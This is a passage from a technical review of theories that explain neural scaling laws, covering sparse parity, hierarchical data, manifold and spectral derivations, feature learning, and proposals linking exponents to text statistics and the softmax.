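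A deep network needs about n_c·m^L examples, where n_c is the number of classes, m is the number of synonyms for each symbol, and L is the number of levels in the hierarchy that generates the data. A network with only two layers needs a fixed share of all possible inputs. For example, with 8 classes, 8 synonyms for each symbol, symbols grouped in pairs, and three levels, the deep network needs about 4,096 examples, while the two-layer network needs a fixed share of about 16.8 million possible inputs.

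| Levels | Symbols in each input | Examples a deep network needs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 280 trillion |

Each additional level multiplies the data a deep network needs by m, while the number of possible inputs grows much faster. The network keeps its data needs this low by learning to treat synonyms alike. It can find the synonyms because the random rules leave weak correlations between single low-level symbols and the class. Cagnetta and colleagues show that these correlations become visible above the sampling noise at about n_c·m^L examples.

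Sparse parity has no such correlations, because knowing the positions of fewer than k switches doesn't help predict whether the bulb is on. This makes parity much harder than tasks with randomly chosen rules. Deep networks also lose their advantage if training barely changes their internal features.

These results on deep networks come mostly from experiments, with a proof for a simplified network. The learning curve for a single hierarchy is S-shaped, so layers of rules don't produce a power law by themselves.

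### Do local minima explain the need for data?

Sparse parity is slow because of plateaus. Local minima could be a separate reason why training needs so much data.

The presence of many critical points (places where the slope is zero) doesn't necessarily prevent learning. In most of the problems that Ben Arous and colleagues consider, the number of critical points is expected to grow exponentially with the dimension, yet training from a random start succeeds with a number of examples that grows only as a power of the dimension. However, their proof assumes that the average loss falls steadily as the correlation increases from zero to one. It therefore shows that training can succeed despite many critical points when the loss has a broad downward trend, but not that large networks usually have such a trend.

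Lavie and colleagues describe the common argument that bad local minima are rare in large networks because there are so many dimensions. If each of 100 directions independently had an even chance of curving upward, a point with zero slope in all of them would be a minimum about once in 10^30 cases. Real directions aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, and exceptions are easy to construct.

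One way to construct a local minimum in a network of any width uses rectified linear units, a common kind of neuron that outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If the weights make every unit's input negative on every training example, the network gives the same output for all the examples. When that output is the average of the correct answers, it has the lowest squared error of any constant output. A small change to the weights leaves every unit's output at zero, so it can't reduce the error.

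A wide network is unlikely to start training with every unit off for every example. If each unit independently had a 10% chance of being off for every example, ten units would all be off in one of every 10 billion starts. With a thousand units, this would practically never happen. Training could still reach that state later, for example after a step that is much too large.

Edelman and colleagues mention another way training can get stuck. They consider networks in which each neuron starts with connections to fewer than k switches. If all its other weights start at exactly zero, the average gradient is also zero, so training can't progress. They avoid this by giving the other weights small nonzero values, which are enough to move the network off this flat region.

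Small networks also seem to have more trouble learning. Barak and colleagues found that two-layer networks with only k neurons, barely enough to represent the answer, learned reliably only with batches of at least 16 examples. This fits the idea that wider networks are less likely to get stuck, but it doesn't show whether the failed runs ended in local minima or were still on a plateau when training stopped.

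On a plateau, more data makes the estimate of the slope more accurate, so training can move in the right direction. In a local minimum of the average loss, the slope is zero, so a more accurate estimate doesn't help. The remedies there are a new starting point, a wider network or enough noise to move training out of the minimum. Local minima therefore mainly affect whether a run succeeds, while plateaus affect how much data it uses.

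Local minima could explain a power law in data only if the share of sub-problems on which training gets stuck fell as a power of the amount of data. None of the results above predicts this, so plateaus are the more plausible explanation.

### Trading width and luck for data

A larger network can make up for a shortage of examples. Edelman and colleagues prove a lower bound that covers four resources at once: the number of parameters N, the number of training steps T, the precision ε of the gradient, and the probability q of success. For gradient descent to learn every sparse parity with probability greater than q, it needs

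N·T/ε² > (q/2)·C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of candidate sets. The precision again costs about 1/ε² examples. Accepting a success rate of one in a thousand instead of one in two therefore lowers the minimum 500-fold.

The bound is weak for small problems. With n = 100, k = 3 and q = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 40,000, and a network with 1,000 parameters exceeds it within 41 steps even if ε is 1. With k = 20, the right-hand side is 1.3×10^20, so even with a million parameters and a million steps, each gradient estimate would need over 100 million examples.

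Width helps because each neuron starts with different weights. Suppose each neuron starts connected to j random switches. The chance that these include all k working switches is about (j/n)^k. A neuron that has them all needs only about j^(k−1) examples to pick them out, instead of n^(k−1). Edelman and colleagues call such neurons winning lottery tickets, and a wider network has more of them.

For even k, they prove that training succeeds when width grows as (n/j)^k and the number of examples as j^(k−1)·n²·log n. If k = 4, halving j requires a network 16 times wider but one-eighth as much data. When j is proportional to n, the width doesn't depend on n, but the number of examples grows roughly as n^(k+1). When j stays constant, the number of examples grows only as n²·log n, but the width grows as n^k.

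About 200,000 training runs support the trade-off. The networks had 10 to 100,000 neurons and trained on 100 to 1,000,000 examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and steps. More data usually helped, but for narrow networks it sometimes lowered the success rate or slowed training.

These runs reused a fixed set of examples. When Barak and colleagues trained networks on an unlimited supply of new examples, extra width shortened training only up to a point. Width also helps only if training changes the neurons' weights substantially. If the weights stay close to their starting values, the number of examples needed grows as n^k, however wide the network is.

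Edelman and colleagues also tested networks on 16 real tabular classification tasks. Wider networks almost always did better on small samples, and some outperformed random forests, which usually work well on such data. Like sparse parity, these tasks have many irrelevant inputs, so width may help less with text.

If it carries over to language models, larger models need fewer examples to learn a sub-problem. The additive formula for loss can't represent this, because its data term doesn't depend on model size.

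### Which limits are proved?

The statistical query bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but it applies only to learners that use noisy averages. Gaussian elimination avoids it by using individual examples. Gradient descent can avoid it too, if the gradients are very accurate and the network is specially built for the purpose. Edelman and colleagues' bound also assumes that gradient noise may take the worst possible form, whereas the noise in real training is random. Neither bound proves that an ordinary network needs n^k examples.

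There is no comparable proof for learners in general. If a small share of the bulb's readings are wrong, Gaussian elimination no longer works, and researchers believe that every method takes a number of computing steps that grows as n^(c·k) for some constant c. Several cryptographic schemes depend on this conjecture, which remains unproven. It concerns computing time, but the number of examples needed to identify the answer is still small.

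Other hardness results depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it separately. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists results that relied on the hypothesis. One is that finding k points in a network that are all linked to each other takes time that grows roughly as n^k, much like a search for k working switches. That limit may still be correct, but it needs a new argument.

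The refutation has not made such searches faster in practice so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The bounds for sparse parity, the information exponent and the leap do not rely on the hypothesis, so they still hold.

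### From difficulty to a power law

Hard sub-problems produce a power law only if their difficulties cover a wide range and are spread out in a particular way. If all sub-problems are equally common and equally hard, the network learns them at about the same dataset size, so the loss stays flat and then drops sharply. The two derivations below use arbitrary numbers for illustration, not measurements of language.

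Suppose the sub-problems come in levels. Each level takes 10 times as much data to learn as the one before and contributes half as much to the loss. With D examples, the network has learned about J = log10(D) levels, up to a constant. The remaining levels contribute

2^(−J) + 2^(−J−1) + 2^(−J−2) + … ∝ 2^(−J)

so the reducible loss is proportional to 2^(−log10 D), which equals D^(−ln 2/ln 10). The data exponent a_D is therefore ln 2/ln 10, or about 0.30. This is close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported, but only by coincidence.

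The tenfold increase in data could come from a random hierarchy with m = 10, where each extra level of rules multiplies the data needed by 10. In sparse parity with 100 switches, each additional working switch multiplies the data needed by about 100. If parities with one more working switch mattered half as much, a_D would be ln 2/ln 100, or about 0.15.

Each level may need more data partly because it is rarer. If each level matters half as much as the one before because it comes up half as often, rarity accounts for a factor of 2 in the data needed and difficulty for the other factor of 5. Without the extra difficulty, each level would need only twice as much data as the one before, and a_D would be 1.

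With levels this far apart, the loss would fall in large, visible steps. For the curve to be smooth, the levels must be closer together. For example, if each level takes 26% more data than the one before and matters 7% less, the exponent is still about 0.30.

The loss follows a power law only if importance falls by a constant factor from each level to the next. If every level matters equally, each tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount, so the curve is logarithmic until the levels run out. If the j-th level matters in proportion to 1/j², the loss falls only as 1/log D, which is slower than any power law.

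The other derivation starts from the earlier model, in which the k-th most common sub-problem has frequency p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)). *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model with the right functions built in can learn a sub-problem from a single example, whereas a neural network needs several because it has to discover the function. The derivation assumes that rarer sub-problems are also harder, so that the number of examples needed for sub-problem k is τ_k ∝ k^δ.

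The earlier condition for the last sub-problem the network can learn, at rank n, becomes D·p_n = τ_n. This gives

D ∝ n^(α+1+δ), and therefore n ∝ D^(1/(α+1+δ))

The reducible loss is proportional to n^(−α), as before, so

a_D = α/(α + 1 + δ)

With δ = 0, this is the earlier formula.

| Tail exponent α | δ | Data exponent a_D | Data multiple to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 4 |
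| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.29 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.17 | 64 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.12 | 360 |

If rarer sub-problems are easier, δ is negative and the loss falls faster. This could happen if learning the common sub-problems makes the rare ones easier to learn.

Differences in difficulty can also produce the power law by themselves, when every sub-problem is equally common. If the share of sub-problems that need more than t examples falls as t^(−β), then the share still unlearned after D examples falls as D^(−β). But we would still have to explain why difficulty follows a power law.

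Measured exponents can't separate the effects of difficulty and rarity. If all sub-problems are equally hard, Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted exponents correspond to α of about 0.58 and γ of about 0.60, where γ sets how fast the number of sub-problems a network can hold grows with its size. If difficulty instead grows in proportion to rank (δ = 1), the same exponents fit equally well with α = 1.15 and γ = 0.30. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure the frequency or difficulty of the sub-problems directly.

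## Theories of smooth learning from data geometry and spectra

A learning curve can follow a power law even if the task has no separate sub-problems. The learner may instead be approximating a single complicated function, with each new example making the approximation slightly more accurate. Theories based on this idea are attempts to derive the exponent from the shape of the data.

### Classical rates and parameter counting

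The two standard rates in classical learning theory, 1/√D and 1/D, come from how random errors shrink when averaged. A model's error rate on D training examples is an average, so it typically differs from the true error rate by about 1/√D.

A model's parameters behave the same way. With a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data, each fitted value is off by about 1/√D. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of these errors, so the excess loss falls as 1/D.

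Counting parameters gives a bound on how much data is enough. A model chosen from many candidates may fit the training examples by luck, and more candidates make this more likely. With M candidates and D training examples, the gap between training error and true error is very likely to be at most about √(ln M / 2D). A network with N parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(16N) possible settings, so ln M is about 11N. Keeping the gap below 0.1 then takes about 550 examples per parameter. Bounds based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension don't depend on the number of bits, but this dimension also grows at least roughly in proportion to N. Both approaches therefore suggest that data should grow with parameters.

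These bounds cover the worst case, so they can require far more data than a real network needs. If a network has as many parameters as examples, the bound above allows a gap of more than 2, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) point out in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* that very wide networks can have many more parameters than examples without overfitting. The bounds still hold, but the number of parameters seems to be a poor measure of how flexible a trained network is.

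Hoffmann and colleagues' rule that data and parameters should grow in equal proportion is weak evidence for parameter counting, despite the resemblance. Parameter-counting bounds limit the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones. In a single pass over the data, each example is new to the model, so there is hardly any gap to limit.

Measured exponents are usually far below 0.5 because the classical rates assume that the right answer lies within a fixed, manageable set of functions. At the other extreme, if we assume only that the function has a maximum steepness, the best guaranteed error falls as D^(−1/d) for inputs with d dimensions, according to *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (Spigler, Geiger and Wyart, 2019). At that rate, halving the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs with 3,072 numbers each, would take 2^3072 times as much data. Spigler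 and colleagues measured exponents of about 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Real images are therefore much easier to learn from than their number of pixels suggests, but harder than the classical rates suggest.

### Cutting a surface into pieces

One reason may be that realistic images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel settings. Most random settings look like static, and realistic images may lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called a manifold. Spigler and colleagues estimated its dimension from how quickly the distance to the nearest neighbor shrinks as a dataset grows, and found about 15 dimensions for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10.

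Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive a_N from this picture. Suppose a network divides a d-dimensional surface into small cubes with sides of length s and makes a separate prediction in each. Covering the surface takes about s^(−d) cubes. If each cube uses a fixed number of parameters, then

N ∝ s^(−d), and therefore s ∝ N^(−1/d)

Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces. The gap between a smooth curve and a straight line across a short stretch of it is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. Cross-entropy also rises with the square of small errors in the probabilities. In both cases

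reducible loss ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

so a_N is about 4/d.

If d = 20, for example, a_N is 0.2, and ten times as many parameters make the cubes' sides 11% shorter and the loss 37% lower. Halving the loss takes 32 times as many parameters, while halving the sides takes about a million times as many. So the power law can continue over many orders of magnitude while the network's resolution changes only modestly.

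Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training student networks to imitate a teacher, a network with random weights and 2 to 19 inputs. They measured d from the activations, the numbers the student's last hidden layer produces for each input. Treating each input's activations as a point, they found that point's two nearest neighbors. In d dimensions, the second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 2^(−d), which is 1 in 4 on a flat sheet and about 1 in a million in 20 dimensions.

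| Test | Dimension implied by the exponent (4/a_N) | Measured dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with 3 inputs | 3.3 | 2.98 |
| Teacher with 6 inputs | 4.9 | 5.31 |
| GPT-type language models | 53 | at least 90 |

The theory also held in a less obvious case. When the teacher was the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of six, the measured dimension was roughly the total for the two functions, but the exponent matched the prediction for the six-input function alone. The student can learn the two functions separately, and the one with more dimensions limits its progress.

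The results on real data were mixed. Small image networks matched the prediction quite well on CIFAR-10, although even the smallest overfitted somewhat. On MNIST and two other image datasets, the loss didn't follow a clear power law.

For language, the measured dimension is far from the prediction. The result is still consistent with the theory, which predicts only that a_N should be at least 4/d, since a_N can be larger when the function has a simple structure that makes it easier to learn. But any sufficiently large measured dimension would satisfy that condition. The measurements are also unreliable above about 20 dimensions, where they usually come out too low. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, the dimension was only about 7, so one number may not describe text at all scales.

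The figure of 53 dimensions comes from Kaplan and colleagues' a_N of 0.076, which they fitted without a floor. The theory concerns the reducible loss, so an exponent fitted with a floor is more appropriate. Hoffmann and colleagues' value of 0.34, which was fitted with a floor, implies only about 12 dimensions, which makes the mismatch worse.

### When noise is the limit and when resolution is

Sharma and Kaplan's derivation covers model size. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the derivation to data and explains when the classical 1/D rate should appear instead.

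A network trained on far more examples than it has parameters comes close to the lowest loss it can reach. The remaining excess loss comes from chance variation in which examples it saw, and for any task it shrinks as 1/D, where D is the number of examples. Bahri and colleagues call this regime variance-limited. They observed exponents close to 1 in networks with roughly a thousand parameters, across several image datasets and network designs.

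A network with far more parameters than training examples can fit every example and must interpolate between them. Bahri and colleagues call this regime resolution-limited. The distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so by the same argument, a_D is also about 4/d. Model size has the same two regimes. The exponent for parameters is about 4/d when data are plentiful. When a network is already very wide for its data, the remaining effect of width shrinks as one over the width.

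Teacher-student experiments again matched 4/d, but the relation was less clear for real images. Bahri and colleagues also changed the images and their labels separately, and in these tests the exponent a_D depended much more on the images. Merging the 100 categories of one dataset into broader ones left a_D unchanged, while adding noise to the images of another changed it considerably.

Language models have data exponents well below 1, which suggests that resolution limits them. The published formulas differ in the other regime, where data are plentiful for a given model size. In Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula, the penalty for limited data shrinks as 1/D in that regime, while in Hoffmann and colleagues' additive formula it keeps the same small exponent at every dataset size. Neither formula matches the theory's conditions exactly, because compute-optimal training stops long before the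 loss stops improving.

### Learning patterns in order of strength

Another group of theories starts from models simple enough to solve. A kernel is a formula for how similar two inputs are. A kernel method predicts the answer for a new input by weighting the training answers using these similarities. This is equivalent to fixing a list of features in advance and learning only the weight of each one. In a random-feature model, a network with random weights computes the features, and training adjusts only the last layer.

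Mathematicians can break such a model into modes, which are patterns across the whole range of inputs. Each mode has an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the model's features express it. The list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. If the inputs lie on a circle, for example, the modes are waves, and broader waves usually have larger eigenvalues.

These models apply directly to some neural networks. With suitable starting weights, an infinitely wide network trains exactly like a kernel method, because its features hardly change during training. The corresponding kernel is called the neural tangent kernel.

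The 2020 theory of Bordelon and colleagues predicts the error on each mode separately. An extra example reduces the error by a larger percentage on modes with larger eigenvalues, so the model learns the strongest patterns first. In one test with 20-dimensional inputs, the error dropped sharply near 20 examples, as the model learned the linear patterns, and again near 210, as it learned the quadratic ones. The theory also matched the learning curves of wide but finite networks, including one trained on MNIST.

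A power law in the spectrum leads to a power law in the loss. Suppose the i-th mode contributes λ_i ∝ i^(−(α+1)) to the loss until the model learns it. Without noise, each example gives one equation, so D examples determine roughly the first D modes. The loss that remains is

L ≈ Σ λ_i over i > D ∝ D^(−α)

A model with N features can represent only about N modes, which gives a loss proportional to N^(−α). The two exponents are therefore equal.

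Spigler and colleagues used a similar sum to predict exponents on real images. They measured how much of the correct answer lay in the modes ranked beyond D, and predicted exponents of 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, compared with measured values of about 0.4 and 0.1. Even the small difference for CIFAR-10 matters, because halving the error would take about 20 times as much data with the predicted exponent as with the measured one.

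In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) examined where such spectra come from. They found approximate power laws in the pixels of CIFAR-10 and in the numerical representations of tokens from Wikipedia. But images with 3,072 numbers each have only 3,072 such eigenvalues, which limits how far the power law can extend. Passing the images through random nonlinear features extended it, while a linear transformation did not.

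In Maloney and colleagues' model, the loss stops following the usual power law once the number of model features or examples exceeds the number of underlying features that generated the data. Until then, it is best to increase examples and model features equally, given suitable protection against overfitting. This agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, though Maloney and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to networks that learn their own features.

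The spectral and manifold theories may describe the same thing. Bahri and colleagues note that if a kernel on a d-dimensional surface has t continuous derivatives, its eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)). In the typical case they fall at that rate, so α = t/d. With more dimensions, the spectrum then falls more slowly and the exponent is smaller.

### How modes resemble sub-problems

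The spectral and sub-problem derivations both rank the things to be learned, find the boundary between learned and unlearned, and add up what is left unlearned. The eigenvalue λ_i has the same role as the frequency p_k. The boundaries differ because an example can carry information about every mode, but only about the sub-problems it contains. D examples therefore determine roughly D modes but only roughly D^(1/(α+1)) sub-problems, so a_D is α in the spectral theory and α/(α+1) in the sub-problem theory.

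Even this difference disappears under some training methods. When gradient descent makes a single pass over the data, it learns a mode in a number of steps proportional to 1/λ_i. Michaud and colleagues likewise assume that learning a sub-problem takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p_k. The exponent is then α/(α+1) in both theories. The 2020 formula of Bordelon and colleagues gives the same exponent when training uses a fixed penalty on large weights.

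However, a mode differs from a skill because its eigenvalue depends on the network's features as well as the data, and so combines rarity with difficulty. For instance, the parity of k hidden switches out of n comes up in every example, but its mode has a tiny eigenvalue, so a model with fixed features needs about n^k examples to learn it. Brill's percolation model treats the two ideas separately, by including both distinct clusters and surfaces to approximate.

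### Networks that learn their own features

Fixed features can be unsuited to the target function. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) gives a simple case in which a kernel does not improve with more data because it uses patches too small to represent the function. Real networks can adjust their features during training, so a theory that assumes fixed features may predict the wrong exponent for them.

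In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) trained an image network to tell dogs from horses. They compared it with two neural tangent kernels, one from the same network at the start of training and one from an infinitely wide version of that network.

| Learner | Data exponent a_D | Data multiple to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
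| Kernel of the finite network | 0.185 | 42 |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 |

The trained network kept its advantage at widths from 16 to 1,024 and under several changes to the training method. In a separate test with a fixed number of examples, making the network extremely wide worsened its performance toward that of the infinite kernel.

Vyas and colleagues also extracted kernels from trained networks. These kernels improved with more training examples and kept improving through most of training. But a kernel from a network trained on a fixed number of examples still had a worse exponent than the network itself. The network's better exponent therefore seems to come from continuing to learn features as data increases, though the experiments cover only two-way image classification.

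Fixed-feature theory can still describe what happens after the features form. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) reproduced learning curves on realistic data, including some with features taken from trained networks, in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*. Maloney and colleagues suspect that feature learning isn't essential to scaling laws, since their model has a power law without it. Vyas and colleagues' results are compatible with that, because they show a change in the exponent but not in the kind of curve.

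Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, calculate how large that change should be. Their model can strengthen or weaken its initial features during training. Suppose that with fixed features the loss falls with training steps t as t^(−b). If b is above 1, feature learning lowers the curve but doesn't change its slope. If b is below 1, which is more typical of real data, the exponent rises to

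2b/(1 + b)

With b = 0.2, for example, the exponent rises to 0.33, and halving the loss takes 8 times as many steps instead of 32. The exponent rises because the features keep growing stronger during training, which speeds up the learning of the remaining modes. The exponent for model size stays the same, because the model can only reweight features it already has.

The formula accurately predicted how fast four-layer networks learned functions on a circle. It also fitted networks trained on a million artificial digits. On a larger set of artificial photographs, the loss matched the formula at first but then fell faster than predicted, so reweighting the initial features probably doesn't capture everything such networks learn.

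If the spectrum follows i^(−(α+1)) and the correct answer gives equal weight to every mode, then b = α/(α+1). The competing theories then predict different relations between a_N and a_D:

| Theory | a_N | a_D | s | a_D if a_N = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare sub-problems | α | α/(α+1) | α + 1 | 0.26 |
| Surface cut into pieces | 4/d | 4/d | 1 | 0.35 |
| Fixed features, fitted fully without noise | α | α | 1 | 0.35 |
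| Fixed features, one pass | α | α/(α+1) | α + 1 | 0.26 |
| Learned features, one pass | α | 2α/(2α+1) | α + 0.5 | 0.41 |

Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gives a_N of about 0.35 and a_D of 0.37, though a_D rises to 0.45 if the five odd runs are included. Both values are closer to the predictions for equal exponents or learned features than to 0.26. This is only weak evidence for those theories, because a_D depends so much on five runs. The one-pass results also assume squared error and plain gradient descent, whereas language models use cross-entropy and more elaborate optimizers.

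*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies feature learning when the training answers contain noise. The simplest network in the paper multiplies each input by two weights in turn. Weight decay on both weights sets weak connections to exactly zero, so only the inputs with stronger connections affect the output.

Suppose the squared importance of the i-th input falls as i^(−(α+1)). With D examples, noise hides the inputs whose squared importance is below about 1/D, so the network finds roughly the first D^(1/(α+1)) of them. With well-chosen weight decay, the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the sub-problem formula. Once there is enough data to detect even the least important input, the excess loss falls at the classical rate of 1/D. With too little weight decay, the network starts to fit the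 noise, and the loss rises again as the number of examples approaches the number of inputs.

The inputs in this model vary equally in every direction, so nothing would make a method with fixed features learn the important directions first. The power law comes entirely from the function that the network has to learn.

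## Whether the data must already contain a power law

Most of the theories above assume a power law in the data, either in how often sub-problems come up or in the spectrum of the inputs, and derive the exponent of the loss from it. Some researchers now argue that the exponent comes from the model or the training process instead. Training on different text could change how much more data each further improvement takes if the exponent comes from the data, but would only multiply the reducible loss by a constant if it comes from the model.

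### Predicting the exponent from statistics of text

The most direct case for the data comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predict a language model's data exponent from two statistics of its training text, without fitting anything to the learning curve. The idea is that more data lets a model make use of words further back. The derivation has four steps (β and γ have different meanings here than in earlier formulas):

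1. For every pair of tokens, compare how often they appear n places apart with how often they would by chance. The strongest pattern in this table of differences weakens with distance as n^(−β).
2. With D training tokens, random noise in the table is about D^(−1/2). The pattern at distance n stands out from the noise only once D exceeds about n^(2β). The longest context the model can use is therefore n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).
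3. The entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls toward a floor. The part above the floor shrinks as n^(−γ).
4. If the model makes good use of the n* tokens within its reach, its reducible loss is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), which is D^(−γ/(2β)).

So a_D = γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

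| Text | γ | β | Predicted a_D | Measured a_D (95% interval, first 8 points) | Data multiple to halve reducible loss, as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.173 to 0.185 | 42 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147 to 0.161 | 140 |

On TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times the data and lowers the reducible loss by about 20%.

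The fourth step assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within its reach. If the error from poor use of that context shrinks as D^(−δ), the data exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens on TinyStories and found that δ was larger than γ/(2β), as the theory requires. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

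They also measured the loss separately for each context length n. When they divided the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplied the loss by n^γ, the curves fell almost on top of one another. This is stronger evidence than one matching slope, because many curves had to agree. One exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88.

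The tests cover a narrow range. The GPT-2-style models had 98 to 600 million parameters, the LLaMA-style models were trained only on TinyStories, and the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens. The WikiText value of γ was fitted to only three points, because the entropy at longer contexts had not settled. On TinyStories, the measured exponent falls to between 0.149 and 0.175 when the fit includes all 12 points. Because nobody can count every possible context, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, though several kinds of model gave similar values.

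The same reasoning can also produce a power law from data that contain none, as the evenly spaced levels of difficulty did earlier. If using each extra token of context requires 10% more data and removes 2% of the reducible loss, then a_D = −ln 0.98/ln 1.1, or about 0.21.

### Power laws from random graphs

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests whether training data must contain a power law for the loss to follow one. Its simplest training data come from random walks on a graph of 8,192 nodes with about 53,000 links placed at random, so a typical node has 13 neighbors. Each step of a walk goes to a random neighbor, and a small Transformer learns to predict the next node. The walks visit all nodes about equally often, and the correlation between two points on a walk falls exponentially with the distance between them. The loss still followed a power law in both the number of parameters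 and the amount of data.

The table's a_N is the exponent for parameters when the amount of data is fixed, and its a_D is the exponent for data when model size is fixed. The paper calls these α_D and β_N, respectively, using the subscript for the quantity held fixed. All the results are for two-layer Transformers that saw their data once.

| Training data | a_N | a_D |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
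| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Word pairs: each token depends only on the one before | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer Transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer Transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

A power law is unsurprising here. A learner that counts how often each node follows each other node is estimating a fixed list of numbers, so its excess loss falls at the classical rate of 1/D. Any finite table of probabilities therefore gives a data exponent of 1 once the learner has seen enough data. Only exponents below 1, such as the 0.75 on the larger random graph, need further explanation. Nothing in the data obviously accounts for that shortfall, so the network or its training probably does. Training could matter because, with a single pass over the data, fewer examples also means fewer training steps.

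The same experiments show that the exponents depend on the data. Going from word pairs to real text roughly halved a_N and lowered a_D from 0.55 to 0.41. The fall in a_D is less certain, since its value on real text varied by about 0.09 between model sizes. The fits also depended on which points they included, and the random-graph results needed a careful search for good training settings. Giving the links unequal weights, still without putting a power law in the data, made the curves cleaner. The best exponential fit in the amount of data then had 41 times the squared error of the power-law fit, up from 24 times with equal weights.

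### An exponent of one third from the softmax

Another proposal is that the power law comes from the last step of a language model. In that step, a function called the softmax turns each token's score into a probability proportional to e raised to that score. To put nearly all the probability on one token, the model has to raise that token's score far above the rest.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied a single layer followed by a softmax, which learns to imitate a fixed layer of the same kind. The learner's weights soon point in roughly the right direction, but they still have to grow. Let w be their overall size. Most inputs have a clear winner and cost almost nothing once w is large. The remaining loss comes from inputs whose top two scores are nearly tied, and the share of inputs that close to a tie is proportional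 to 1/w. Therefore

L ∝ 1/w, and the slope of the loss is proportional to 1/w²

Gradient descent changes w at a rate proportional to the slope, so

dw/dt ∝ 1/w², which gives w ∝ t^(1/3) and L ∝ t^(−1/3)

Here t is training time, the number of steps weighted by step size. Halving the reducible loss takes eight times as much training time, regardless of the frequencies in the data. The argument requires only that the correct probabilities are peaked, meaning concentrated on a few tokens, and that w is large but far below the value that would match them. The loss fell roughly exponentially when the target probabilities were flat. The exponent stayed at 1/3 even when Liu and colleagues gave the inputs a power-law structure.

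They then looked at Pythia, a family of public language models with saved copies from throughout training. *Neural Scaling Universality* reports fitted time exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 for four of these models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. These exponents agree well with the prediction, but the proposed mechanism matches less well. The spread of the models' scores grew at about the predicted rate early on and then stopped growing, while the loss kept falling. Liu and colleagues attribute the later progress to weights changing direction, for which they have only an informal explanation.

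Their derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train language models with optimizers such as Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of one-layer model in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*. They split the loss into one part from weights that are too small and another from weights that point the wrong way. Both parts fell with an exponent of about 1/3 under plain gradient descent, but the exponents were 0.48 and 0.08 under Adam, so a single Adam run followed no clean power law. When they chose the best step size for each amount of data, however, the lowest loss fell as D^(−0.34) with either optimizer. Five other optimizers gave similar results, though one reached 1/3 only when the batch size could also vary.

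Lee and colleagues also point out that the exponent could change depending on how often inputs in the data come close to a tie. If the share of inputs within a small gap g of a tie falls as g² instead of g, the rough calculation above gives L ∝ 1/w² and L ∝ t^(−1/2). The exponent of 1/3 therefore still depends on an assumption about the data, though it doesn't require frequencies to follow a power law.

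### The universality hypothesis

*Neural Scaling Universality* adds model size to this account. It proposes

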